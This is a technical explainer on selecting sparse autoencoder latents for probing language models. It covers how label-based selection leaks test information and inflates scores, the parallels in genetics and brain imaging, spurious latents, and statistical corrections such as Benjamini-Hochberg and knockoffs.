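In another check, Chanin replaced an SAE with random weights and adjusted its threshold to keep the same number of latents active. On three of the datasets, a probe on the best five random latents reached an accuracy of 0.744, compared with 0.858 for the real SAE. A random direction usually carries a little information about many concepts, so using class labels to choose from 16,384 of them can turn up five that happen to be useful. A sparse probing score is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a random dictionary of the same size.

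### Choosing without labels

A label-free method chooses latents using only their activations. The simplest such method keeps the latents with the highest total activation over a collection of texts. In the example with four latents, the latent for formal prose ranks first with a total of 68, and the other three have totals of 8, 6 and 1. This method favours latents that are strongly active on all texts, which are rarely the most informative.

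Choosing latents by firing frequency, the share of texts on which a latent is active, removes the influence of activation strength. Researchers can set a lower limit to exclude latents that almost never activate and an upper limit to exclude those that almost always do. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 images in 100 equal classes and dropped latents that occurred more than 1,000 times. A latent specific to one class should occur about 100 times. A lower limit may exclude latents for rare concepts, because those latents rarely activate.

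These statistics depend on the texts used to compute them. If half of the texts are French because the researcher collected them for a French probe, French latents will activate often, and choosing by frequency will favour them even though it doesn't use the labels. Computing the statistics on general text avoids this bias.

Random subsets are a useful baseline, but a small random subset of latents gives a probe almost no information. If 100 of 16,384 latents are active on a typical token, 16 random latents include an active one on only about one token in ten. Random neurons do much better because most neurons have some activation on most tokens.

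Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. Kantamneni and colleagues trained one of their baselines, a logistic regression, on the leading components of the layer's activations. The components are not latents, so this baseline gives no list of units to interpret. The leading components may also miss a concept that causes little variation. The PCA baseline in SAEBench is only partly label-free, because it treats the components as latents and chooses among them by the difference in means between classes.

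The last option is to keep the whole dictionary and penalise the probe's weights. An L2 penalty, which adds λ(w₁² + w₂² + …) to the loss, shrinks the weights but leaves nearly all of them nonzero, so the probe may use thousands of latents. An L1 penalty leaves fewer latents in the probe, but the labels then determine which ones.

### Mean difference compared with the whole dictionary

Gallifant and colleagues tested whether the whole dictionary works better than a few latents chosen by mean difference. They used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and its instruction-tuned version, with public SAEs for an early, a middle and a late layer. The task was to detect toxic text in five languages. For each text, they summed each latent's activation over all tokens, then binarised the total, setting it to 1 if it was above 1 and to 0 otherwise.

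Binarising stops strong latents from dominating. In the example with four latents, latent 1 becomes 1 on all eight texts and so has no influence. But latent 4 never rises above 1, so it becomes 0 everywhere, and the probe loses the only latent that could identify the third French text.

The researchers trained logistic regressions on all the binarised latents, on the 10, 20 or 50 latents with the largest mean differences, and on the model's hidden state at the last token. In an experiment that varied the amount of training data, the F1 scores were:

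| Input to the probe | F1 score |
|---|---|
| all latents, binarised | 0.85–0.90 |
| hidden state at the last token | 0.80–0.85 |
| latents chosen by mean difference | 0.75–0.80 |

The results are less clear when they also include probes trained on one language and tested on another. Gallifant and colleagues write that mean-difference selection consistently did worse than the full set, but also that it had a higher average score and varied less. The full set reached the highest individual scores. Its average was almost the same as the hidden state's, at 0.794 and 0.792 in the middle layer of the base model.

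These results do not show that the mean difference chooses the wrong latents. The full set contains at least 16,000 latents and the selected sets at most 50, so the gap may only mean that information about toxicity is spread over more than 50 latents. Judging the selection method would have required comparing its 50 latents with 50 chosen another way.

They did test one label-free method on a wider range of text classification tasks. It keeps the 20 or 50 strongest latents on each token, sets the rest to zero and adds up what remains. It did better with 50 than with 20, and sometimes slightly better than binarising the full set. The average score for the full set fell as the SAEs became wider, most of all without binarising.

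### A good classifier can hide a bad ranking

Suppose one team ranks neurons with its own classifier and reports an accuracy of 90 per cent from the top 50. Another team uses a different ranking and a different classifier and reports 85 per cent. The first team may have the better ranking, or only the better classifier. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that this confusion is common. They compared three rankings:

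- The linear ranking trains a linear classifier on all neurons and orders them by the average size of their weights.
- The Gaussian ranking is the greedy method of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, which assumes that activations follow a normal distribution.
- The probeless ranking extends the mean difference to several classes by adding up the absolute differences between every pair of class averages.

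They used each ranking in its proper order and in reverse, with the supposedly worst neurons first, and added a random order, making seven orders in total. They gave the first k neurons from each order to both a linear and a Gaussian classifier, for values of k up to 150. The classifiers predicted grammatical properties of words, such as gender or tense. The neurons came from layer 2, 7 or 12 of multilingual BERT, each of which has 768 neurons. With nine languages and 13 properties, not all of which occur in every language, there were 156 configurations.

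In almost half of the configurations, all three proper orders did better than the random order and all three reversed orders did worse than it, as expected, regardless of the classifier.

Surprisingly, in some of the other configurations, the Gaussian classifier with random neurons, or even with a reversed ranking, beat the linear classifier with the linear ranking once k was large enough. In others, the linear classifier with random or reversed neurons beat the Gaussian classifier with the Gaussian ranking. Someone who compared only the final accuracies would have concluded that the lowest-ranked neurons were the most informative.

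Both patterns come from the classifiers. The Gaussian classifier was better at memorising which label goes with which word, as its lower selectivity on control tasks showed. Most part-of-speech configurations followed the first pattern, and memorising helps most with parts of speech because many function words always have the same label. The second pattern occurred where few neurons were both informative and normally distributed. In those cases, adding neurons could lower the Gaussian classifier's accuracy, sometimes below that of always guessing the most common label.

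Keeping the classifier fixed while changing the ranking separates the effects of the two. When Antverg and Belinkov did this with the linear, Gaussian and probeless rankings, each ranking's original order usually beat a random order, and the random order beat the reversed one, so all three rankings put informative neurons near the top. The linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own for small sets of neurons, but its own ranking was better for larger sets. The probeless ranking usually came third, although it did best when they changed the chosen neurons to alter the model's output.

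A comparison of rankings should therefore include random and reversed orders, and preferably a second classifier that was not used to make the rankings. If the reversed order scores as well as the original, the score is not evidence for the ranking.

For SAE latents, controls that reverse or randomise the ranking are too easy to beat, because most of the latents they select do not activate on the dataset. A harder control draws random latents that activate about as often as the chosen ones.

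### How far rankings agree

Two rankings can select different units and still lead to similar scores. Antverg and Belinkov compared the top 100 of the 768 neurons in each ranking. Two random rankings would share 13 of these on average, and three would share 1.7. In every configuration, the three real rankings had more neurons in common than random rankings would. The linear and probeless rankings usually overlapped most, probably because both favour neurons that separate the classes.

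The rankings differed more in how consistently they chose the same neurons for a property across languages. For grammatical number, 70 of the probeless ranking's top 100 neurons were the same in Spanish and French. The Gaussian ranking rarely showed any such consistency.

Rankings of SAE latents agree less. Gallifant and colleagues compared the 20 latents with the largest mean differences with the 20 that mattered most in a probe trained on the whole dictionary. The overlap shrank as they added training data and disappeared with the most data. More data should make each ranking more reliable, so the disagreement is probably not just noise. A likelier reason is that only the probe's ranking reflects how latents work together.

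The lists also depended on the language of the training texts. For probes trained on the whole dictionary of the base model, the top 20 latents for toxicity in English and in Russian had a Jaccard similarity (the number of latents in both lists divided by the number in either) of 0.24, or about eight shared latents. For English and Chinese it was 0.06, or about two. Anyone who wants to interpret the chosen latents, and not only use them for prediction, should therefore choose them by at least two methods and report which ones every method chose.

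## How choosing with labels inflates the score

Choosing latents with class labels can greatly inflate a probe's test score if the labels of the test texts influence the choice. Even a probe on pure noise can then score close to 1. If researchers choose the latents using only the training texts, the test score is a fair estimate of how well the probe will do on new texts of the same kind.

### Choosing latents is part of training

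A probe on 16 of 16,384 latents is a probe on the whole dictionary with 16,368 of its weights fixed at zero. The labels determine which weights are zero, just as they determine the values of the other 16. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) makes the same point about brain recordings, describing selection as a special case of weighting in which every weight is 0 or 1. Choosing latents is therefore part of training the probe and has to be done without the test texts.

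Choosing latents using only the training texts can still pick the wrong ones, but this lowers the test score instead of raising it. Suppose there are 100 training texts, half of them French, and each latent has a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A latent unrelated to French will still have different averages on the two classes, typically by about 0.2. Among 16,384 such latents, the 16 largest differences will all exceed about 0.66. A latent with a true difference of 0.5 will exceed that only about one time in five, so an unrelated latent will usually take its place. The unrelated latents add only noise on the test texts.

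Kantamneni and colleagues trained some of their probes on as few as two examples, which is far too few to choose latents reliably. They chose the latents using only the training examples, so poor choices lowered the SAE probes' scores, as they should.

### Sixteen latents chosen from noise

To see how large the bias can be when the test texts are also used to choose the latents, suppose the activations of all 16,384 latents are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever the text. No latent then carries any information about French, so every possible probe has a true AUC of 0.5.

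A researcher has N texts, half of them labelled as French. The researcher calculates the mean differences on all N texts, keeps the 16 latents with the largest, and only then sets some texts aside as a test set. The probe adds up the 16 activations, after reversing the sign of any latent that was less active on the French texts. Its expected AUC follows in four steps:

1. The average of a latent over N/2 texts has a variance of 2/N. The difference between two such averages has a variance of 4/N, and so a standard deviation of 2/√N.
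2. The chosen latents are the most extreme 1 in 1,024. In a normal distribution, values this extreme lie on average 3.56 standard deviations from zero, so the chosen latents have an average difference of 3.56 × 2/√N = 7.12/√N.
3. Adding up 16 latents makes the gap between the classes 16 × 7.12/√N = 114/√N. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of √16 = 4, so the gap is 28.5/√N standard deviations wide.
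4. For normal distributions, the AUC is Φ(gap/√2), which is Φ(20.2/√N).

The texts set aside for testing also show the gap, because they were part of the data that produced it. On average, a random subset of the texts shows the same gap as the full set.

| Texts | Average difference of the chosen latents | Gap in standard deviations | Expected "test" AUC | True AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.71 | 2.85 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
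| 1,024 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.5 |

Fitting the probe's weights only on the training part hardly reduces the inflation. The researcher chose the latents using labels from both parts of the data, so the latents differ between the classes in both, and the signs the probe learns from the training part also work on the test part. If the researcher had chosen the latents using only the training part, these differences would not recur in the test part, and the expected AUC would be 0.5.

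The same steps give a general formula for k latents,

AUC = Φ(m√(2k/N))

where m is how far the chosen latents lie from zero on average, in standard deviations of the mean difference. Using more latents increases the bias. With 100 texts, a single chosen latent reaches 0.72, compared with 0.98 for 16. With 1,024 texts, 128 latents reach 0.93, compared with 0.74 for 16. The size of the dictionary matters much less, because m grows slowly. Choosing 16 from a million latents instead of 16,384 raises the result for 1,024 texts from 0.74 to only 0.79.

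### Sparse and correlated latents

The activations of real latents are neither independent nor normally distributed, and both differences usually reduce the bias. If the noise of every pair of chosen latents has a correlation of 0.1 after the sign reversals, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of √(16 + 240 × 0.1) = 6.3 instead of 4. The AUC for 100 texts then falls from 0.98 to 0.90. If all 16 were copies of one latent, their sum would have the same AUC as that latent alone, 0.72.

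Suppose the latents are sparse, and each is active on exactly three of the 100 texts, at random. By chance, about a quarter of the latents (some 4,000) will be active only on French texts or only on other texts. Suppose a probe uses any 16 of these to rank a random French text against a random other text. Each latent has a 6 per cent chance of being active on one of the two, and if it is, it helps the probe rank them correctly. The probability that all 16 are inactive on both texts, which leaves a tie, is 0.94¹⁶ = 0.37. The AUC is therefore 0.63 + 0.37/2 = 0.81, although the latents contain no information.

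Many latents in a real dictionary don't activate on any text in a small dataset, which leaves fewer to choose from, but this also makes little difference to the score. In the example with normal distributions and 100 texts, choosing from 1,000 usable latents would still give an AUC of 0.94.

If the latents carry information about the concept, bias can raise the score less, because AUC cannot exceed 1. A probe with a true AUC of 0.97, for example, can gain at most 0.03. The bias therefore matters most when the network represents the concept weakly or not at all, which is also when a researcher is most likely to rely on the score to decide whether the network represents it.

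### The same mistake in genetics and neuroscience

Geneticists ran into this problem when they began to measure the activity of thousands of genes in a few dozen tissue samples. They looked for small sets of genes that distinguished tumours from normal tissue, and several groups reported error rates near zero with only two or three genes. *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) showed that these error rates were too low because the researchers had used the same samples to choose the genes and to test them.

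In one of the studies they examined, the researchers chose the genes using all the samples, then split the samples at random into a training set and a test set 200 times and averaged the test errors. Every test sample had therefore already been used to choose the genes.

Ambroise and McLachlan reanalysed two well-known datasets, one with 62 colon samples and 2,000 genes and the other with 72 leukaemia samples and 7,129 genes. They estimated the error by cross-validation. They split the samples into folds, trained a classifier on all folds but one, tested it on the remaining fold, and repeated this for each fold. They compared choosing the genes once, using all the samples, with choosing them again in each round, using only the training folds.

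| Data | Error, genes chosen once on all samples | Error, genes chosen anew for each fold |
|---|---|---|
| colon | 6.5% with three genes | about 15% with eight or more genes |
| leukaemia | 0% with three genes | about 5% |
| colon, shuffled labels | about 10% with eight genes, close to 0% with 128 | 40–45% |

For the last row, they shuffled the tumour and normal labels of the colon samples 20 times and repeated the whole analysis each time. No classifier could do better than guessing on such data, but the faulty procedure found 128 genes that seemed to classify nearly every sample correctly. The corrected error is a little below 50 per cent because there were 40 tumours and 22 normal samples.

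The bias was smaller for leukaemia, where the two classes are easier to tell apart. It almost disappeared for the colon data when Ambroise and McLachlan removed six samples with doubtful labels. They note that this is expected, because without the difficult samples almost any set of genes would give a low error.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues found the same mistake in brain imaging. In their main example, people in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers first used all the scans to select voxels (small volumes of the brain) that responded differently in at least two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It seemed to decode both the kind of object and the judgement task with over 90 per cent accuracy.

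When they replaced the brain data with random numbers, the results were about the same. They then selected the voxels without using the test runs, and the accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, the accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while the accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75 per cent, which was still significant. The faulty analysis had therefore exaggerated a real effect and produced a false one that looked equally convincing.

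They also checked all 134 functional brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. In 57 of them (42 per cent), at least one analysis used the same data for selection and for the result, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. The researchers do not think all these papers were wrong, because some of the distortions may have been small or irrelevant to the main claim. They call circular analysis "the error that beautifies results" because it makes findings more attractive to authors, reviewers and editors.

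Researchers can safely use all the texts to select latents if the selection ignores the labels. If they choose latents by how often they fire over the whole dataset, for example, shuffling the labels would not change the choice. But some methods that seem neutral depend on the labels. Suppose a dataset has 100 French texts and 900 others, and a researcher keeps the latents with the highest sum of the two class averages. Each French text then counts nine times as much as each non-French text, so the method favours latents that happen to be unusually active on these French texts. Kriegeskorte and colleagues give the same warning about experiments with unequal numbers of measurements.

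### Selection outside the cross-validation loop

Many researchers choose a probe's settings, such as k or the penalty on large weights, by cross-validation within the training set. If they first choose the latents using the whole training set, each left-out fold has already influenced that choice, and the cross-validation scores are too high. The final test score can still be unbiased, because they didn't use the test set to choose the latents or the settings, but they may choose the wrong settings.

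Suppose a researcher has 1,024 training texts and a dictionary with one good latent, whose average on French texts is 2 standard deviations away from its average on other texts. The other 16,383 latents are noise. The researcher ranks all the latents by mean difference on all 1,024 texts, then uses cross-validation to choose among three values of k, again adding up the chosen latents with equal weights.

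| k | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on new texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 128 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Cross-validation favours 128 latents, because the 127 that fit by chance seem to add information in every fold. On a separate test set, the probe scores 0.55. That score is accurate, but the probe is bad, and the researcher might conclude that the network hardly represents French, even though a single latent would have scored 0.92. A probe with trained weights would give the good latent more weight, so its score would usually drop less.

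If the researcher instead re-ranks the latents for each fold, leaving out that fold's texts, cross-validation gives approximately the scores in the last column and correctly favours k = 1.

### Picking the best of many test scores

Test labels can also leak when they aren't used to rank latents. Suppose a researcher trains many probes properly, on different layers or SAEs, and reports the one with the highest test score. That score is partly luck. On a balanced test set of 100 texts, the AUC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of 0.058, so it will often be 0.55 or 0.45 instead of 0.5. The more probes the researcher compares, the more luck tends to inflate the highest score.

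| Number of useless probes | Expected best AUC, 100 test texts | Expected best AUC, 1,000 test texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 16,384 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

The last row shows the effect of scoring every latent in a dictionary on the test set and reporting the best one. The table assumes the scores are independent. Real probes tend to get the same texts right and wrong, so picking the best one usually inflates the score by less than the table shows.

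Averaging over many tasks reduces the bias further. If someone compares ten equally good SAEs by their average AUC over 113 independent tasks, each with 100 test texts, the winner's average will be too high by only about 0.008. But picking the best SAE separately for each task inflates every winning score, so averaging those scores doesn't remove the bias.

A public test set makes it harder to avoid choosing by test score. The *SAE Probes Benchmark* lets anyone run the tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues on any SAE that a common software library can load. A team that tries 50 SAE designs on these tasks and publishes the best one has chosen by test score, even if it trained each probe correctly. The team can avoid this by using some of the tasks to choose a design and reporting that design's score on the others.

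### Near-duplicate texts

Even if researchers split the data first, copies of the same text can end up in both the training and test sets. News sites reprint agency stories, code files begin with the same licence, and a dataset may contain several excerpts from one book. If a test text is nearly identical to a training text, the probe can get it right by fitting the training text, without learning anything general.

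Suppose a probe correctly classifies every test text that has a near-copy in the training set, but only 70 per cent of the others. If 10 per cent of the test texts have a near-copy, the reported accuracy is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 100 = 73 per cent. Choosing latents with labels makes it easier for a probe to classify near-copies correctly, even if it has few weights, because among thousands of latents some will be active on a particular group of near-identical texts and on little else.

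In the probing test of SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues drop the first 150 characters of each code file to avoid licence headers, a step they call a crude attempt. A more thorough solution is to remove near-duplicates and put all the texts from one document, author or website on the same side of the split. This matters even more when the examples are single tokens, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. Kriegeskorte and colleagues similarly recommend keeping each brain-scanning run on one side of the split, because measurements within a run are related to each other.

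### Autoencoders trained with class labels

An ordinary SAE is trained without labels, so training gives it no information about which test texts are French. Some newer designs do use labels in training. *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) trains an SAE on labelled images while learning a table of how strongly each latent belongs to each class. An extra term in the training loss rewards the SAE when the latents active on an image belong to that image's class. This is meant to make the latents for a known concept easier to find and edit, because the labels shape the dictionary from the start instead of only being used to search it afterwards.

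With such an SAE, the labels influence both which latents enter the probe and what each latent responds to. A valid test set excludes every image whose label was used to train the SAE.

Stępień and colleagues represented each ImageNet photograph by a vector from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. They trained the SAEs on ImageNet's training images and evaluated them on its separate validation images. The table of latents and classes correctly classified 75 to 80 per cent of the validation images without a separate probe, depending on the version of the SAE.

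The researchers also trained a version with shuffled labels. It classified 0.1 per cent of the validation images correctly, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. The versions trained with the real labels therefore owe their score to a connection between images and labels that also holds for new images. The researchers do not report how they chose settings such as the weight of the extra loss term. If they compared settings on the validation images, the reported accuracy would be slightly too high, but choosing among a few settings could not explain the difference between 0.1 and 75 per cent.

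The risk is greater for people who later reuse an SAE trained with labels. Someone might take ImageNet's training images, split them at random into a new training and test set, and train a probe on the SAE's latents. The probe would never see the labels of the new test images, but the SAE would already have learned from those labels. Anyone who reuses such an SAE therefore needs to know exactly which examples it was trained on.

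*ProbeSAE* takes a related approach for language models. It fine-tunes existing SAEs together with a sparse probe, then fits a new probe for each evaluation. The new probe still uses latents that the labels influenced during fine-tuning, so here too, the fine-tuning data must exclude the test texts.

### What published SAE probing studies did

Kantamneni and colleagues ranked the latents on training examples only, so the test labels did not affect which latents entered a given probe. They chose the penalty on large weights by cross-validation for training sets of 4 to 128 examples, and with a single validation set for larger ones. The paper does not say whether they ranked the latents again for each fold. If they didn't, some probes may have had a poor penalty, but the test scores would still be valid.

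They do report "a slight leakage of test data", because they chose the number of latents and the SAEs for their main experiments by comparing average test AUCs across the datasets. The effect is probably very small, since they relied on broad trends, such as better results with more latents. It would also have favoured SAE probes, which still did worse than ordinary probes, so it cannot explain the paper's main conclusion.

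When they compared eight SAE designs, they averaged each SAE's test AUC over all datasets and kept the L0 with the highest average for each design. Choosing L0 by test score makes every design look slightly better than it is. It could distort the comparison between designs only if some had many more values of L0 to choose from or much noisier scores. They found a slight improvement in newer designs, but it was not statistically significant.

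Karvonen and colleagues score SAEBench's probes on separate test examples but do not say which examples they use to rank the latents. For their test of feature absorption, they say they choose the latents on the training set and look for absorption in the test set.

Another SAEBench test measures how well an SAE can remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model. It runs many combinations of three settings, discards those that harm the model's other knowledge, and reports the one with the strongest effect on the dangerous questions. Because the test chooses and scores the settings on the same questions, the chosen settings would probably do slightly worse on new ones. The score is still acceptable for comparing SAEs that all go through the same search.

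Gallifant and colleagues evaluated all their probes by five-fold cross-validation. Their main method binarises every latent and doesn't use labels to select any, so it cannot leak labels at that step. Labels could have leaked only in their comparison method, which chose latents by mean difference, and only if they chose the latents before making the folds. Such a leak would have raised the comparison method's scores. That method did worst when they varied the amount of training data, so a leak could not explain the full dictionary's advantage in that experiment.

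Sometimes researchers choose only the layer by its test score, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did for each of the 113 tasks. This inflates the score much less than choosing latents on the test set would, because a model has a few dozen layers at most and neighbouring layers give similar scores. Shabalin and Piotrowski could still have avoided the inflation, with no downside, by choosing the layer by its validation score.

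### How to avoid leakage

A researcher can prevent most of these problems by treating everything that uses labels as part of training:

1. Remove near-duplicates and group the remaining texts by source. Then set some groups aside as the test set, before calculating anything from the labels.
2. Divide the remaining groups into folds. For each fold, rank the latents on the other folds, train probes on the top k for every value of k and every penalty under consideration, and score them on the fold left out. If the layer or the SAE is also undecided, compare the candidates in the same way.
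3. Pick the combination with the best average score. Rank the latents again on all the training texts, and train the final probe.
4. Score this probe on the test set once.

If the test score is disappointing and the researcher changes the probe and tests it again, the test set has become a validation set. The researcher then needs new texts to get an unbiased score.

With only 100 or 200 texts, a separate test set may be too small to be useful. Nested cross-validation tests on every text, using a probe chosen and trained without that text. An outer loop leaves out one fold at a time as the test set, and an inner loop chooses the settings from the remaining texts, as in step 2. *Correcting for selection bias via cross-validation in the classification of microarray data* explains why choosing genes calls for these layers of validation. With five outer and five inner folds, the researcher ranks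 the latents six times per outer fold (five times in the inner loop and once for the final probe), or 30 times in total. This takes little time because mean differences are quick to calculate.

Each outer fold may lead to different latents and a different k, so the average score describes the whole procedure, not one list of latents. Ambroise and McLachlan warn that with thousands of genes to choose from, the sets chosen in different folds may have only a few genes in common.

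To check for leaks, the researcher can shuffle the labels at random and repeat the whole analysis, including the selection. Shuffling removes any real link between the labels and the activations, so the average AUC over many shuffles should be about 0.5. In the example with 1,024 texts of pure noise, choosing 16 latents before splitting would give about 0.74 on shuffled labels too, which would reveal the error. The activations stay the same, so the researcher doesn't need to run the language model again.

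The shuffled scores also show whether the real score could be due to chance:

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If none of 199 shuffles matches the real score, p = 1/200 = 0.005.

Researchers have to shuffle the labels before choosing the latents. If they choose them with the real labels and shuffle only to retrain the probe, the chosen latents will be unrelated to the shuffled labels. The shuffled scores will then be close to 0.5 even if the original selection used the test set, and a probe on pure noise will seem highly significant. If the SAE itself was trained with labels, researchers also have to train a new SAE on the shuffled labels, as Stępień and colleagues did.

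Shuffling the labels can also fail to reveal near-duplicates. If two copies of a text receive different labels, training on one doesn't help the probe classify the other, and the average score stays at 0.5. Giving all copies of a text the same shuffled label solves this, because a probe that recognises the copies will then score above 0.5.

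## How choosing with labels distorts what the features are said to mean

Even when the test score is unbiased, the chosen latents may have little to do with the concept. Choosing by label selects latents that correlate with the label in that dataset, whatever they represent. The test texts usually come from the same sources as the training texts, so a shortcut that works on the training set also works on the test set.

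### Punctuation, numbers and text length

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the best single latent for each of their 113 tasks. On the task of telling human writing from ChatGPT text, latent 105150 reaches a test AUC of 0.82, but it activates mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The probes read only the last token of each text, and in this dataset the ChatGPT texts more often end in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

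Several other tasks had a best latent that looked equally unrelated to the label:

| Task | Latent | Automatic description | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| human or ChatGPT text | 105150 | statistical or numerical data | 0.82 |
| headlines from the Obama years | 10555 | strings of numbers | 0.78 |
| texts about causes | 89524 | questions, especially with "Why?" | 0.95 |
| news topics (three tasks) | 106376 | mathematical or programming notation | 0.99 |

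Kantamneni and colleagues attribute the scores in the last row to text length. In another task, the same latent separates short texts from long ones with an AUC of 1.00. A researcher who had studied only one of the three news topics might have called this latent the one for that topic.

An odd description doesn't prove that a latent is spurious, because the description may be wrong. Latent 105150 responds to punctuation, not statistics. Latent 50817 is described as detecting the names of researchers, but it picks out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.99 and does seem to respond to Italian things.

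Ordinary probes learn the same shortcuts. Kantamneni and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the full activation vector for the ChatGPT task and ran it on millions of tokens of general text. It too was most active on punctuation, because of a flaw in the dataset.

A well-known test of spurious latents uses short biographies of nurses and professors. In the training set, gender matches profession perfectly. Marks and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on this set, but it was only 63 per cent accurate on biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated. They found the latents with the largest effect on the probe, switched off those that a person judged irrelevant to the profession, and trained the probe further, which raised its accuracy to 93 per cent.

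This task may be too easy to show that latents are needed. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reports that deleting gendered pronouns and titles and training a probe on an earlier layer gives 93.7 per cent accuracy. A reply to the post points out that latents can expose a correlation nobody has noticed, whereas you can delete the gendered words only if you already suspect them.

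### Choosing the negative examples

The choice of negative examples, those without the concept, also affects which latents look best. Gurnee and colleagues discuss a probe for politicians. If all the examples are people's names, the probe cannot distinguish a unit for politicians from a unit for politics in general. If the negative examples are random tokens, it cannot distinguish a unit for politicians from a unit for people, because few random tokens are names.

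Suppose an SAE has one latent for people's names, one for anything political and one for politicians' names, and that each is equally active on everything it detects. Their AUCs for "is a politician" depend on the negative examples:

| Negative examples | People's names | Anything political | Politicians' names |
|---|---|---|---|
| other people's names | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| political words that are not names | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
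| random words, 1% names and 1% political | 0.995 | 0.995 | 1.00 |
| half other names, half political words | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Only the last set of negatives clearly favours the right latent. In the first two rows, two latents separate the classes perfectly, and mean-difference selection would rank the one with larger activations first.

The neuron that responds to both paper titles and section titles had an F1 score above 0.95 for paper titles when the negatives were random tokens. If the negatives had included as many section titles as there were paper titles, its precision would have been about 0.5 and its F1 score about 0.67.

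If the negatives for "is in French" were all in English, they would not rule out latents for accented letters, for Romance languages or for any text that isn't English. Spanish and Italian negatives would rule out the last two, and French sentences without accents would rule out the first. In general, for each rival description, the dataset needs examples that fit the rival but not the concept, and examples that fit the concept but not the rival.

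Precision and recall can suggest which other interpretations of a neuron to consider. When Gurnee and colleagues probed Pythia 6.9B for passive verbs, they found a neuron with high recall but low precision, because it activates on all passive verbs but also on neighbouring prepositions and some other participles. Another neuron, which they found by probing for verbs, has high precision but low recall, because it activates on most verbs but not on passive ones. Neither neuron matches the grammatical category they used to find it.

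### Testing thousands of latents at once

Some latents correlate with the label only by chance. Researchers often test for this with a p-value, the probability that an unrelated latent would show a difference between classes at least as large as the one observed. If you test 10,000 latents unrelated to French and accept those with p below 0.05, about 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 will pass.

In a 2009 experiment, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after that experiment, reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the model's activations correlated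 with sentiment at p < 0.05.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With 10,000 latents, only those with p below 0.000005 pass, so many real ones may fail. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false finds among the accepted latents. For m latents and a target rate q:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
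2. Give the i-th smallest a limit of i × q/m.
3. Find the last p-value that is within its limit, and accept that latent and all those before it.

Here is an example with ten latents and q = 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.020 | no |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | no |
| 6 to 10 | 0.2 or more | 0.030 to 0.050 | no |

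The second latent is over its own limit but passes because the third is within its limit. Five latents would pass without a correction, and only one would pass with Bonferroni.

The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. Latents can be correlated in other ways, and *Co-sufficient weighting* (2026) cites recent work on how the procedure can fail for correlated two-sided tests. Dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m makes the procedure valid under any dependence, but with 10,000 latents that sum is about 9.8. Choosing 16 latents on half of the texts and testing only those on the other half is often simpler. The Bonferroni correction then divides 0.05 by only 16, so a p-value has to be below about 0.003.

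Exploratory work can skip the tests if the author says so. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) uses the same small dataset to pick two latents for each class of philosophical prompt and to plot them. One latent was active on 9 per cent of the prompts about paradoxes and on no prompts from the other classes. The author calls such latents candidates, which is about as much as the data can support. If a latent activates on three random prompts from five equal classes, all three will be about paradoxes one time in 125. Among 1,000 such latents, about eight would do this by chance.

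These corrections only guard against results that arise by chance. On a balanced set of 1,000 texts, the punctuation latent's AUC of 0.82 is about 17 standard deviations above the chance level of 0.5, so it would remain significant after any of them.

### Knockoffs

The tests above consider each latent separately. Knockoffs test whether a latent adds information to the others. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied them to an SAE for layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Of the SAE's 32,768 latents, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation, a choice that doesn't depend on the labels. The procedure then runs as follows:

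1. Make a synthetic copy of each latent, called its knockoff, without using the labels. Swapping any latents with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all 1,024 variables unchanged.
2. Train one logistic regression with an L1 penalty on the latents and the copies together.
3. For each latent, calculate W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its copy|.
4. Take the smallest threshold t for which (1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) is at most q.
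5. Select the latents with W ≥ t.

The fourth step works because a latent that adds nothing is as likely to do worse than its copy as to do better. The number of latents below −t therefore estimates how many useless ones are above t.

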